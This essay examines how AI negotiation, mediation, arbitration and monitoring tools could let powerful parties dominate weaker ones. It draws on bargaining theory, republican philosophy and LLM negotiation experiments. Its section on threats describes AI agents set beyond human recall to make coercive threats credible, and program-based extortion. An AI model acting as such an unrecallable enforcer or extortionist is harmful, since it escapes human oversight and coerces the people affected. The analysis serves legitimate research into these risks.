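# How AI tools for coordination could serve domination

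## AI tools for coordination, and what it means to dominate with them

AI coordination tools are AI systems that help people, companies or states find a joint course of action, agree on it, check that everyone keeps to it, or enforce it. Some negotiate for one party, some mediate between several, and others monitor agreements or settle disputes. Advocates hope these tools will help rivals reach deals that now fail for lack of trust or time. They could also help a strong party force its terms on a weak one.

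An AI auditor that helps companies cooperate can also help them dominate others. Suppose that two fishing companies agree to halve their catch so that the stock can recover. Neither trusts the other to do it, and neither will share its logbooks, because they show where the best grounds are. So they hire an AI system that reads both sets of logs, reports only whether each company stayed under its limit, and then deletes the data. With a few more records, the same software could check whether either company sold fish below an agreed price, and so hold together a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices up at their customers' expense. Even if the auditor checked only catch limits, a large company that owned the only harbour could use it to dominate small boats by making them all submit to the auditor, setting the limits alone, and exempting its own fleet.

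### Six tools

The auditor follows a design in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which describes six tools that near-term AI could make possible. The research organisation Forethought published it as part of a series, hoping to help people picture such tools and encourage builders to make them. Cotton-Barratt (2026) introduced the series in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*.

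Fast facilitation looks the most achievable. An AI system privately interviews 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree and differ, and proposes a next step. People approve or complain, and the system revises the proposal until it has broad support.

Automated negotiation gives each party an AI delegate, which learns what its principal (the person it acts for) wants and returns with a proposal and an account of what the principal would have to give up to get more. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediating system that receives confidential information from both sides and shares none of it. Impossibility theorems in economics imply that a mediator finding most of the good deals will sometimes give the parties a reason to lie. Forethought therefore aims for a mediator that rarely rewards lying, or rewards it only slightly.

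The parties add a clause to their contract that sends any dispute to an AI adjudicator. The system reads the contract and asks both sides to confirm its reading. If a dispute arises, it collects documents, interviews the parties, works out how people with different viewpoints would judge the matter, and gives a reasoned decision. Money in escrow, which a third party holds until the terms are met, can then move automatically. The loser can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for a review by human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

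Background networking is a form of matchmaking in which a system, with a user's permission, uses their posts, emails and chat histories to build a private profile of what they want and can offer, then searches a registry for people worth meeting.

Structured transparency applies AI to public oversight. An institution deposits its internal records in a sealed environment, where an AI system compares them with the institution's public statements and flags mismatches, so people need to read very little of the raw data. Forethought intends it for cases like the British Post Office scandal over the Horizon computer system, in which hundreds of people were wrongly prosecuted. Confidential monitoring does the fishing auditor's job between willing parties. The auditor reports its answer, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. Forethought rates confidential monitoring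 as technically difficult because useful versions must be very reliable even when a party may doctor its own data.

### What the designers concede

Forethought's title specifies "defense-favoured" tools because Forethought does not want to speed up every kind of coordination. People can also coordinate to fix prices, run organised crime or stage a coup, and confidential tools would help them hide it. AI companies could collude against the rest of society. If automated systems replace the social ties through which people now cooperate, and reward decent behaviour less than those ties do, selfishness may gradually spread.

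They also expect power to shift. Some actors will get the tools earlier or get better ones. Actors now held back by a particular barrier, such as the difficulty of finding accomplices, will gain more than others when it falls. Individuals and small groups may gain power relative to organisations and states. Facilitation, negotiation and arbitration could all be expensive because they take a lot of computing, so wealthy users might adopt these tools while coordination across whole societies lags behind.

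Background networking also poses a dilemma about how visible to make people's profiles. Companies and states can exploit profiles that are widely visible, but if nobody can see them, criminals can use them to find each other. Forethought offers no settled answer. A similar difficulty affects what Forethought calls charter tech, software that examines constitutions, company charters or treaties for weaknesses. A community can use it to repair its rules, but a faction with sole access can exploit the weaknesses it finds.

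They give three reasons to build the tools anyway: the benefits are very large, someone will build them regardless and probably with less care, and a few versions, such as facilitation done in the open, leave little room for misuse. They regard it as an open question whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Four functions

The six tools do four basic jobs. They supply information about what the other side has done, can do and wants. They let the sides communicate offers, reasons and evidence. They make commitment possible by letting a party bind itself in advance, so that others believe it will carry out a promise or a threat. And they provide enforcement by making sure that whoever commits a breach is penalized for it.

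*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperation as a field of AI research, gives a similar list: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Institutions, such as norms and legal systems, serve several functions, and enforcement is the one that gives them force. The paper also identifies three kinds of problems that could arise.

One is exclusion and collusion. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, but it can hurt everyone else. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and bidders who cooperate can rig an auction. Societies therefore forbid many kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam and firms agreeing on prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on the subject, points out that no clear technical distinction separates cooperation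 from collusion. Even the innocent version of the fishing companies' deal illustrates the problem, since halving the catch will probably raise the price of fish.

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from another "through threats or the use of force". Each cooperative skill has a coercive use. Someone who understands a partner's needs also understands an opponent's weak points. A negotiator who has learned to sound honest can deceive, and a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable.

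Cooperation often depends on coercion. A legal contract works because each party agrees in advance to be punished for breaking it. The Cooperative AI Foundation says social norms also need someone who can punish violations. If designers removed every coercive ability from these tools, they would also lose much of the cooperation.

### How a deal divides its gains

Bargaining theory gives a way to measure who gets what from a deal. The surplus is what the parties gain together compared with no deal. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that only one rule for dividing the gains satisfies four conditions: the parties waste nothing; parties in identical positions get identical shares; the outcome does not depend on the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction; and removing options that the parties would not have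 chosen anyway does not change the outcome. This rule, now called the Nash bargaining solution, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

When the parties are simply dividing a sum of money, and each values every unit of it equally, the rule becomes easy to state: each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. If the total is V and the disagreement payoffs are a and b, then the first party receives

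a + (V − a − b) / 2.

Suppose the two fishing companies can earn 100 between them under the catch limit, and 20 each without it. The surplus is 60, and splitting it equally leaves each company with 50. The first company then buys the harbour and can shut out the second company's boats if the talks fail. The second company's disagreement payoff drops to 0, which raises the surplus to 80. The first company now receives 20 plus half of 80, which is 60, and the second receives 40.

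The deal still produces 100. The first company gained 10 purely by making a failed negotiation worse for its partner, and that damage raised the measured surplus from 60 to 80. Helping parties capture a large surplus therefore doesn't prove that a tool has good effects. A neutral mediator would not have prevented the shift either. If it applied Nash's rule impartially, it would recommend 60 for the first company and 40 for the second, and the second would be right to accept, since it would get nothing without a deal.

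(The equal halves come from the condition about identical positions. If one side simply bargains better, it may take more than half.)

### When advantage becomes domination

A 60–40 split does not by itself amount to domination. If another harbour lies an hour down the coast, the owner of the first has little more than an advantage. Discussions of what else domination requires usually start with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, a person is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (Pettit 1999, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). Domination is that capacity, whether or not it is used. A slave is therefore dominated even if a kindly master never interferes. "Arbitrary" means uncontrolled rather than unpredictable, so learning to read the master's moods makes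 a slave safer but not freer.

Pettit's account explains why people who cannot contest a power have a complaint against it, but it doesn't cover what happens if they can leave. Frank Lovett, another theorist in this tradition, made the difficulty of leaving part of the definition in earlier work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses. On this view, a worker who can easily find an equally good job depends very little on the present boss. Combining the two ideas gives a definition that fits coordination tools: domination is the power to impose terms on others who can neither contest them nor leave without serious hardship. But leaving only helps if there is somewhere better to go. Labour republicans in the nineteenth century observed that workers without land or tools could refuse one employer but not all of them. Similarly, a skipper gains nothing by changing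 harbours if every harbour runs the same auditor on the same terms.

Enforcement can be harsh without being domination. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob doesn't dominate her when he refuses, because he is following her instructions. The same is true of an escrow system that withholds payment from a fishing company for breaking a limit that the company helped to set and can reopen.

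Hegemony is larger than domination. It is a lasting position from which one actor or bloc sets the rules others must live by. The harbour owner could dominate a dozen boats for one season without having any say in how the rest of the coast fishes. It would become a hegemon if its audit terms became lasting rules for the whole coast.

Suppose a company runs an AI mediator that an entire industry depends on, and it could change the settings at will but never has. On Pettit's view, the company already dominates the industry, and only an outside check would reduce that domination. Critics answer that this view finds domination everywhere, since any strong person could overpower a weaker neighbour and any carer could harm a patient. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference. But the neighbour and the carer face prison if they try it, while the mediator's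 owner may face no penalty for changing the settings. If the mediator's users also have no alternative, the owner's power over them counts as domination even if it has never been used.

It is less clear whether a mugger dominates the victim. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2019) distinguishes domination from an opportunity to interfere. On Gädeke's view, domination requires a social order that denies the victim equal standing. An escaped slave who robs a slaveholder at gunpoint holds all the power for a minute or two but is still the dominated party. The definition above gives a similar answer for a different reason, which is that the slaveholder can call on the law the next day and the slave cannot. Several philosophers, including some of Gädeke's allies, deny that a mob boss who collects protection money every week dominates the shopkeeper, because the boss claims no rightful authority.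 Under the definition above the boss does dominate, since the shopkeeper can neither contest the payments nor afford to leave, and that seems enough for domination. Excluding such cases would also excuse much of the coercion between states, which often lack a court that could compel the stronger one.

In Lovett's example, the closest to automated enforcement, a privileged group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges apply them impartially. Lovett argued that this reduces domination because known and reliable rules now constrain the powerful. On the rival, democratic reading, power stays arbitrary until the people subject to it share control of it. If an incorruptible AI adjudicator replaced the judges and applied rules that only the harbour owner could amend, the skippers would be able to plan their season without fearing the owner's temper. But they still could not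 contest the rules, so if they also could not leave, they would remain dominated, however fair each ruling was.

### Tools that need consent and tools that do not

A one-sided tool, such as one that gives negotiation advice, benefits its user even if nobody else has it or consents to its use. A two-sided tool, such as a mediator that both sides must trust, works only if the other party accepts it. Forethought's designs include both kinds, sometimes within a single product.

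| Tool | Main functions | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Information, communication | The people it interviews |
| Automated negotiation | Information, communication | Nobody's for private advice; both sides' for the mediator |
| Arbitration | Commitment, enforcement | Both parties', when they sign the contract |
| Background networking | Information, communication | Each user's, unless someone builds profiles from public data |
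| Structured transparency | Information, enforcement | The institution's, or a law that compels it |
| Confidential monitoring | Information, commitment | The inspected party's |

The need for consent gives the weaker side some protection, because it can veto a deal. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. They suggest that cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, may favour cooperation too, because a listener harmed by it can stop listening. But how much a veto protects the weaker side depends on its disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The small boats' crews may consent to the harbour owner's auditor because they would otherwise have to stay ashore.

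### The argument for hegemony

The fear that these tools will serve domination more than cooperation rests on four premises:

1. The four functions are neutral between ends. Whatever helps parties learn about, talk to, bind and punish one another will do so for coercive terms as readily as for fair ones.
2. Powerful actors get better versions of the tools, or get them earlier.
3. They can turn this advantage into terms that others can neither contest nor refuse at a bearable cost.
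4. Those terms last, even after the advantage that produced them has gone.

If all four premises hold, coordination tools will tend to produce hegemony. The first two, neutral functions and unequal access, lead only to unequal bargains, like the 60–40 split. Getting from an unequal bargain to domination requires the third premise, and getting from there to hegemony requires the fourth, which describes lock-in. A critic could accept that the rich will have better AI negotiators for years and still reject the conclusion, by arguing that weaker parties will keep tolerable alternatives or will renegotiate once they catch up.

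Dafoe and colleagues lean the other way, hypothesizing that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who take part and harms outsiders only as a second-order effect. Gains in cooperative skill add up, whereas gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out when everyone makes them, much as training both players in a chess match leaves the balance between them unchanged. They extend this point about cancelling out to destructive power, citing nuclear deterrence as an example. They also appeal to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to territorial states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones.

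All of this concerns skill that spreads widely. The cancelling argument in particular holds only if both players get the training, and under the second premise they won't get it equally or at the same time. Dafoe and colleagues left open how much the benefits depend on how power and cooperative skill are distributed.

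## Unequal AI negotiators: how the better agent gets the better deal

A party with a better AI negotiator can take more than half of the gains from a deal without buying key infrastructure or making threats. The other party cannot veto advice its counterpart gets in private, so a gap in negotiating skill is the most direct way for unequal access to AI to lead to worse terms for one side.

### How an agent wins without threats

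Suppose a skipper will sell a boat engine for anything above $600, and a buyer will pay up to $1,000. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between benefits both. At $800 they split the $400 surplus equally. At $950 the seller gets $350 and the buyer only $50, but the buyer still has no reason to refuse.

To get $950, the seller's agent has to estimate the buyer's limit. It can start high and come down in steps, using each refusal to refine its estimate. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made larger concessions than the others to close the sale. It took 77% of the surplus as a seller and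 47% as a buyer, the highest share in both roles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and took only 24%, or less than 12% when it bought from o3.

Opening high did not cost o3 any sales overall, since it also closed a larger share of the possible deals than any other model. It even drew weaker sellers into losses. In a third of the negotiations no price could suit both sides, so the right move was to walk away. GPT-4.1, selling to o3, agreed to a loss in 11.5% of those cases. (Bergemann and colleagues compared whole models, so their results can't separate the effect of a high opening from everything else that differs between o3 and its rivals.)

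A good agent also reveals less to the other side. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products and told the buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Many readily revealed them when the seller asked. The sellers then aimed for the full budget, and some buyers paid more than the list price.

An agent can also get a better deal by finding more people to deal with, even if it bargains no better with any of them. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, agents can compare thousands of options and negotiate with several sellers at once. If the buyer's agent finds a similar engine elsewhere for $750, the buyer won't pay the skipper more than that. The surplus shrinks to $150, and an even split gives a price of $675 instead of $800.

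Most contracts cover more than price, so an agent that can keep track of delivery dates, warranties and payment terms together can concede what its principal cares little about in return for something valuable. In theory a strong agent should do best here, but the evidence for this is poor. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, set up a car sale with ten terms and gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The sellers' agents correctly identified what the buyer wanted but tended to concede it. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on what either side valued.

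*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) similarly found that models largely ignored how good their alternatives were, and conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones may have learned to exploit such information. For now, there is better evidence that agents win by opening high, waiting and keeping their limits private than that they win by making clever trades across issues.

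### Project Deal

Most experiments on AI negotiation use simulated sales, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent, which posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack. Once trading began, the employees could not intervene.

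Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. Nobody knew until the end how the markets differed. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

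The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
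| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so $2.68 is more than a fifth of a typical price. Haiku sold one broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that the buyer's model made to the price of the same item, probably in part because the two groups traded different items. Even the item-by-item estimates may be too high, because they cover only completed deals. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as haggled better.

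After the trading, employees looked at their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345). Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That is a little too strong, because 28 people were too few to detect a moderate preference for Opus, and the split does lean that way.

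Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who did so paid no less than other buyers.

The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and some of them worried about seeming mean. Both models came from the same company. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and says the market was not especially competitive. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can get better prices from a weaker one, but much less reliable evidence about what would happen if a household negotiated with a large firm.

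### What makes one agent better than another

Other experiments also show a gap, but they complicate the idea that the most capable model always wins. Zhu and colleagues took negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides and replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and weaker buyers paid about 2% more. These figures cover only the 39 product negotiations that every pairing completed, and the models are old. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers whose small models run on their phones while merchants use large ones in the cloud. By their figures, such a shopper would lose a small amount on each purchase.

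Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Among models from one company, the stronger one won as both buyer and seller. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when buying from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when buying from GPT-5-mini. As a seller, GPT-5.2 earned more partly because it held out longer.

This ranking did not hold between companies. When it negotiated with itself, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was about as good as other top models at reaching deals that created value, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. So someone who pays for the most capable model may still get a poor bargainer.

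An agent's patience, which is free to change, mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for how much it would lose from delay, and told both sides the numbers. In negotiations between the two GPT models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was more patient to about 67% when the buyer was. Across a larger set of deals, the experiment's design explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, but patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. In principle, a poorer party could make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

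People differ in how well they write instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 competitors wrote prompts for the same model, and the resulting agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each one, while dominant agents claimed more. This seems to contradict the null result in Anthropic's market. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic compared preferences from a short interview, whereas the competitors tested and revised their prompts over several rounds with prizes at stake.

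*Agentic Interactions* (2026) also had people write the instructions for buying and selling agents, and compared the results with negotiations between humans. Outcomes varied at least as much when the agents negotiated. The paper calls the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and describes it as a new source of inequality, so giving everyone the same model would not make their deals equal.

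### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort these differences into three kinds. Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent, which depends on price, language, digital skills and whether anyone offers one. Quality covers the agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and data, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

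In Anthropic's market, only the quality of the agents varied, since every employee had one. Large firms would probably have more agents as well as better ones. A retailer with a thousand agents could approach every supplier in a region on the same morning, while a small shop could approach only three. Having more agents can partly make up for lower quality, because several ordinary agents sometimes do better than one excellent agent, but adding agents helps little if they are all alike.

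Sharp and colleagues argue that this inequality differs from earlier digital divides because agents act on people's behalf. A slow computer makes its owner less productive, while a weak negotiating agent also makes its owner lose money to people with stronger agents. People with few other resources may rely most heavily on their agents, and would then suffer most from a bad one.

### The case for levelling

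The weakest negotiators today mostly have no help. Large companies already employ lawyers and professional buyers, so a cheap agent adds little for them. It could help a tenant who would otherwise sign the first lease on offer much more. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy points out that negotiating a lease, comparing insurance policies or finding a contractor becomes worthwhile when it takes almost no effort. Studies of AI assistance at work have also found that less experienced staff sometimes gain most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this will hold for agents that do whole jobs with little human input.

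Liang and Xu provide some direct evidence for levelling. Their cheapest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the top group. A mid-priced agent therefore avoids almost all loss-making contracts, and paying more for a better one mainly buys a larger share of the gains.

But the other side will have agents too. Walmart already uses software from Pactum to renegotiate contracts with suppliers, including many that its human negotiators could never have handled one by one. Automation gives those suppliers a chance to negotiate, but against a more capable opponent.

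Whether the side with the weaker agent gains depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 100 and the supplier's weaker agent gets 30 of it. If nobody would have bothered to negotiate that deal without AI, the supplier is 30 better off. If the two firms would have made the deal anyway and split the surplus evenly, the supplier has lost 20. The levelling argument is therefore much stronger for deals that AI makes possible than for deals that would have happened anyway. In Anthropic's market, people with Haiku made fewer deals and got worse prices than people with Opus. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service, which suggests that many valued trading through an agent.

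Using an agent may also be a disadvantage in itself. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) found that players labelled human earned about 7 pence more from a two-player agreement than players labelled AI. The gap appeared whether the label described an AI agent or delegation to AI. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who can't negotiate without an agent will get slightly worse treatment for using one.

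*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that richer people might dominate poorer ones through their agents, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality. It also says agents could weaken the power online platforms now hold over their users. It discusses several remedies, including a basic agent for everyone and a credential system that would match agents of similar ability. Matching would help two people trading a bicycle more than it would help a customer who has to buy insurance from a company that uses the best agent on the market.

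### When a skill gap becomes domination

Nobody dominated the employees who had Haiku, because they could have ruled out any of those deals in advance by setting a different limit, and they risked nothing worse than missing out on a second-hand snowboard.

A more lopsided split would not have changed this. A perfect negotiator could sell the boat engine for $999 and take nearly all the surplus, but then the buyer would lose almost nothing by walking away. Skill affects how the parties share the surplus, but whether one dominates the other depends much more on how bad the outcome would be if they reached no deal.

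Now suppose a tenant will have to sleep in a car if they don't sign a lease, whatever its terms. In the past, such tenants had some protection because a landlord who couldn't tell how desperate they were might settle for less. An agent that can accurately estimate the worst terms a tenant would accept removes that protection. If every landlord in the city has one, looking elsewhere won't help much. If the tenant also has no comparable agent, no way to appeal the rent and no other tenants to bargain alongside, the landlords can impose their terms, and the gap in negotiating skill becomes part of a relationship of domination.

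Small losses could also push people towards that position over time. A household that pays 2% more on $30,000 of negotiated purchases a year loses $600, and savings allow people to refuse a bad job or lease. The experiments cover single deals or a week of trading, so they can't show whether this happens. Sharp and colleagues note that the law handles such harm badly because the harm builds up from many small disadvantages, none of which is a clear wrong.

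They also ask whether inequality between agents should be held to a stricter standard than inequality between lawyers, which most societies tolerate. One argument for this is that a brilliant lawyer can take only so many clients, whereas a company can use its best agent on every customer.

On Pettit's account, the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, whether or not anyone notices it. But an ordinary bad bargain isn't domination just because the buyer fails to notice that it's bad, as long as they could easily have gone elsewhere.

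People's ability to contest their terms depends on whether they can find out that their agent did badly. Someone who knows this can switch to another agent, complain or ask for a second quote. They still have that power if checking is easy and they don't bother. But a right to object is of very little use to people who couldn't have found out without unreasonable effort or expense. Anthropic's employees showed no clear preference for the better agent even when they saw four versions of their results side by side, and an ordinary customer sees only one. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how far free agents fall behind premium ones on the same standard tasks. If someone published those measurements, customers could learn the likely size of their disadvantage before letting an agent negotiate for them.

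## Threats and commitments: when bargaining power becomes coercion

People can walk away from even the most skilled negotiator no worse off than before. A threat leaves them worse off if they walk away, so it can turn an unequal bargain into domination.

### Threats, offers and warnings

The two fishing companies from the earlier example can earn 100 together under a catch limit and 20 each without one. Suppose one company is larger and richer, and it threatens to sell fish below cost until the smaller one runs out of money unless the smaller one accepts most of the cuts in catch. A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm the listener if the listener refuses, by doing something the speaker would otherwise have no reason to do. An offer is a statement that the speaker will make the listener better off if the listener agrees, for example by sharing an ice plant.

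A warning tells the listener what will happen anyway, or what the speaker would choose for its own reasons. If the larger company has a loan to repay next month, it may truthfully say that it will have to sell cheaply without a deal. The smaller company would lose just as much, but the larger one isn't trying to create a new danger. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, uses a similar test. Reminding a partner that taking too much will cancel the round for both players explains the rules, but it is a threat to vow to take everything, and so cancel the round, unless the partner gives up an item.

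Whether something is a threat or an offer depends on what the listener could otherwise have expected. "Pay me and your windows will stay whole" is a threat, even though it is worded as an offer, because the windows were safe before the speaker arrived.

### What a threat is worth

Suppose the price war would leave the larger company with 10 and the smaller with −20. Each would get 20 with no deal and no price war, so the war would cost the larger company 10 and the smaller 40. Neither wants it, but if the smaller company is certain that a price war will follow failed talks, the disagreement payoffs fall from 20 each to 10 and −20. The surplus from a deal rises from 60 to 110. Nash's rule splits it equally, so the larger company gets 10 + 55 = 65 and the smaller gets −20 + 55 = 35.

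Compared with the original even split, the threat has moved 15 from one company to the other, and nobody has spent anything on a price war.

For a given total, the split depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A threat that would hurt both sides equally gains nothing, but a threat that would badly hurt the side making it can still gain that side a larger share if it would hurt the target more. This favours the side with larger reserves.

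At 35, the smaller company is still better off than with the 20 it would have had if the two had never met. But if the price war would leave it with −100, the same rule gives the larger company 105 and the smaller −5. The smaller company would then hand over everything the deal produced and pay another 5. With these numbers, it ends up with less than 20 whenever the threatened outcome is worse than −50, and it accepts the deal only to avoid harm.

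### The threatener's problem

All this assumes that the smaller company believes the threat, but it has good reason not to. Once talks have failed, the larger company gets 20 if it does nothing and 10 if it starts a price war, so it would rather do nothing. The smaller company can work this out, ignore the threat and hold out for 50.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who made this problem central to the study of conflict, argued that a threatener can gain by giving up its freedom to choose. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, and the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

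A threatener can also commit itself partway. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts Schelling's example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. If the smaller fishing company thinks there is a one-in-three chance that failed talks will lead to a price war, its expected disagreement payoff falls to about 7 and the larger company's to about 17. The split becomes 55–45 in the larger company's favor, so the larger company benefits from making the threat even though it probably won't come true.

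The target must also believe that giving in will prevent the threatened harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the files after payment. A tool that makes promises more reliable therefore helps extortionists too.

### What AI could supply

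Anyone making a threat needs to know how much the target can bear. If they demand too much, they must either carry out the threat at a loss or back down and lose credibility. An AI system that can estimate a buyer's highest price from a few refusals might also be able to use a rival's accounts and shipping records to estimate how many weeks the rival could survive a price war.

A firm that threatens a price war also needs to seem unable to back down. Its managers may lose their nerve or take pity on the target, and its bank may press it to stop. If an AI agent controls the budget for the price war and nobody can recall the agent, the target can't count on any of these things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people who want to make threats a reason to take humans out of the decision.

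The Soviet Union came close to this with a system often called Dead Hand. Once officers had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and the link to the leadership had failed, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing. They asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening countries that came to its aid. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. In all three samples, there was at least some evidence that automating the launch added to the effect, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent". Automated threats also had a drawback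 for the threatener, because they made the public more supportive of military spending than vague threats did. Answers to an imagined crisis are weak evidence of what governments would do in a real one, but they suggest there is an incentive to automate.

A company's AI agent usually works poorly as a Dead Hand, a system that carries out a threat automatically, because the company can switch it off and the target knows this. To make the threat convincing, the company would have to give up control of both the money and the decision, and let the target verify that it had done so.

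### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study checkable commitments with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

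Now suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. The players can therefore cooperate in a single round, without a court to enforce the deal or future dealings to protect.

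Readable programs can support extortion in the same way. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates a theorem by Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004. The theorem says that any feasible payoffs can arise if each player gets more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, so very unequal outcomes can be equilibria as long as both players get more than 1.

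For example, Ann could submit a program that cooperates with probability 7/11 if Bob's program is sure to cooperate, and always defects otherwise. If Bob complies, he averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and Ann averages about 3.73. If he refuses, he gets at most 1. This is an equilibrium if Bob's program cooperates only with Ann's exact program, because then Ann can't gain by switching either. Bob can read Ann's code, so he knows she isn't bluffing. CliqueBots rely on the same transparency to cooperate with each other.

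Bob would have liked to make the same demand of Ann, so the outcome depends largely on who commits first. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) predicts that agents with commitment devices will compete to be the "Stackelberg player", who commits first and leaves the others to adapt.

Language models can already predict what simple strategies will do from their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. In a separate test, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could read their opponents' earlier code. Agents told to deceive where it helped did not do much better than their opponents.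 But Ann's program doesn't deceive anyone, so a better understanding of its code would not protect Bob.

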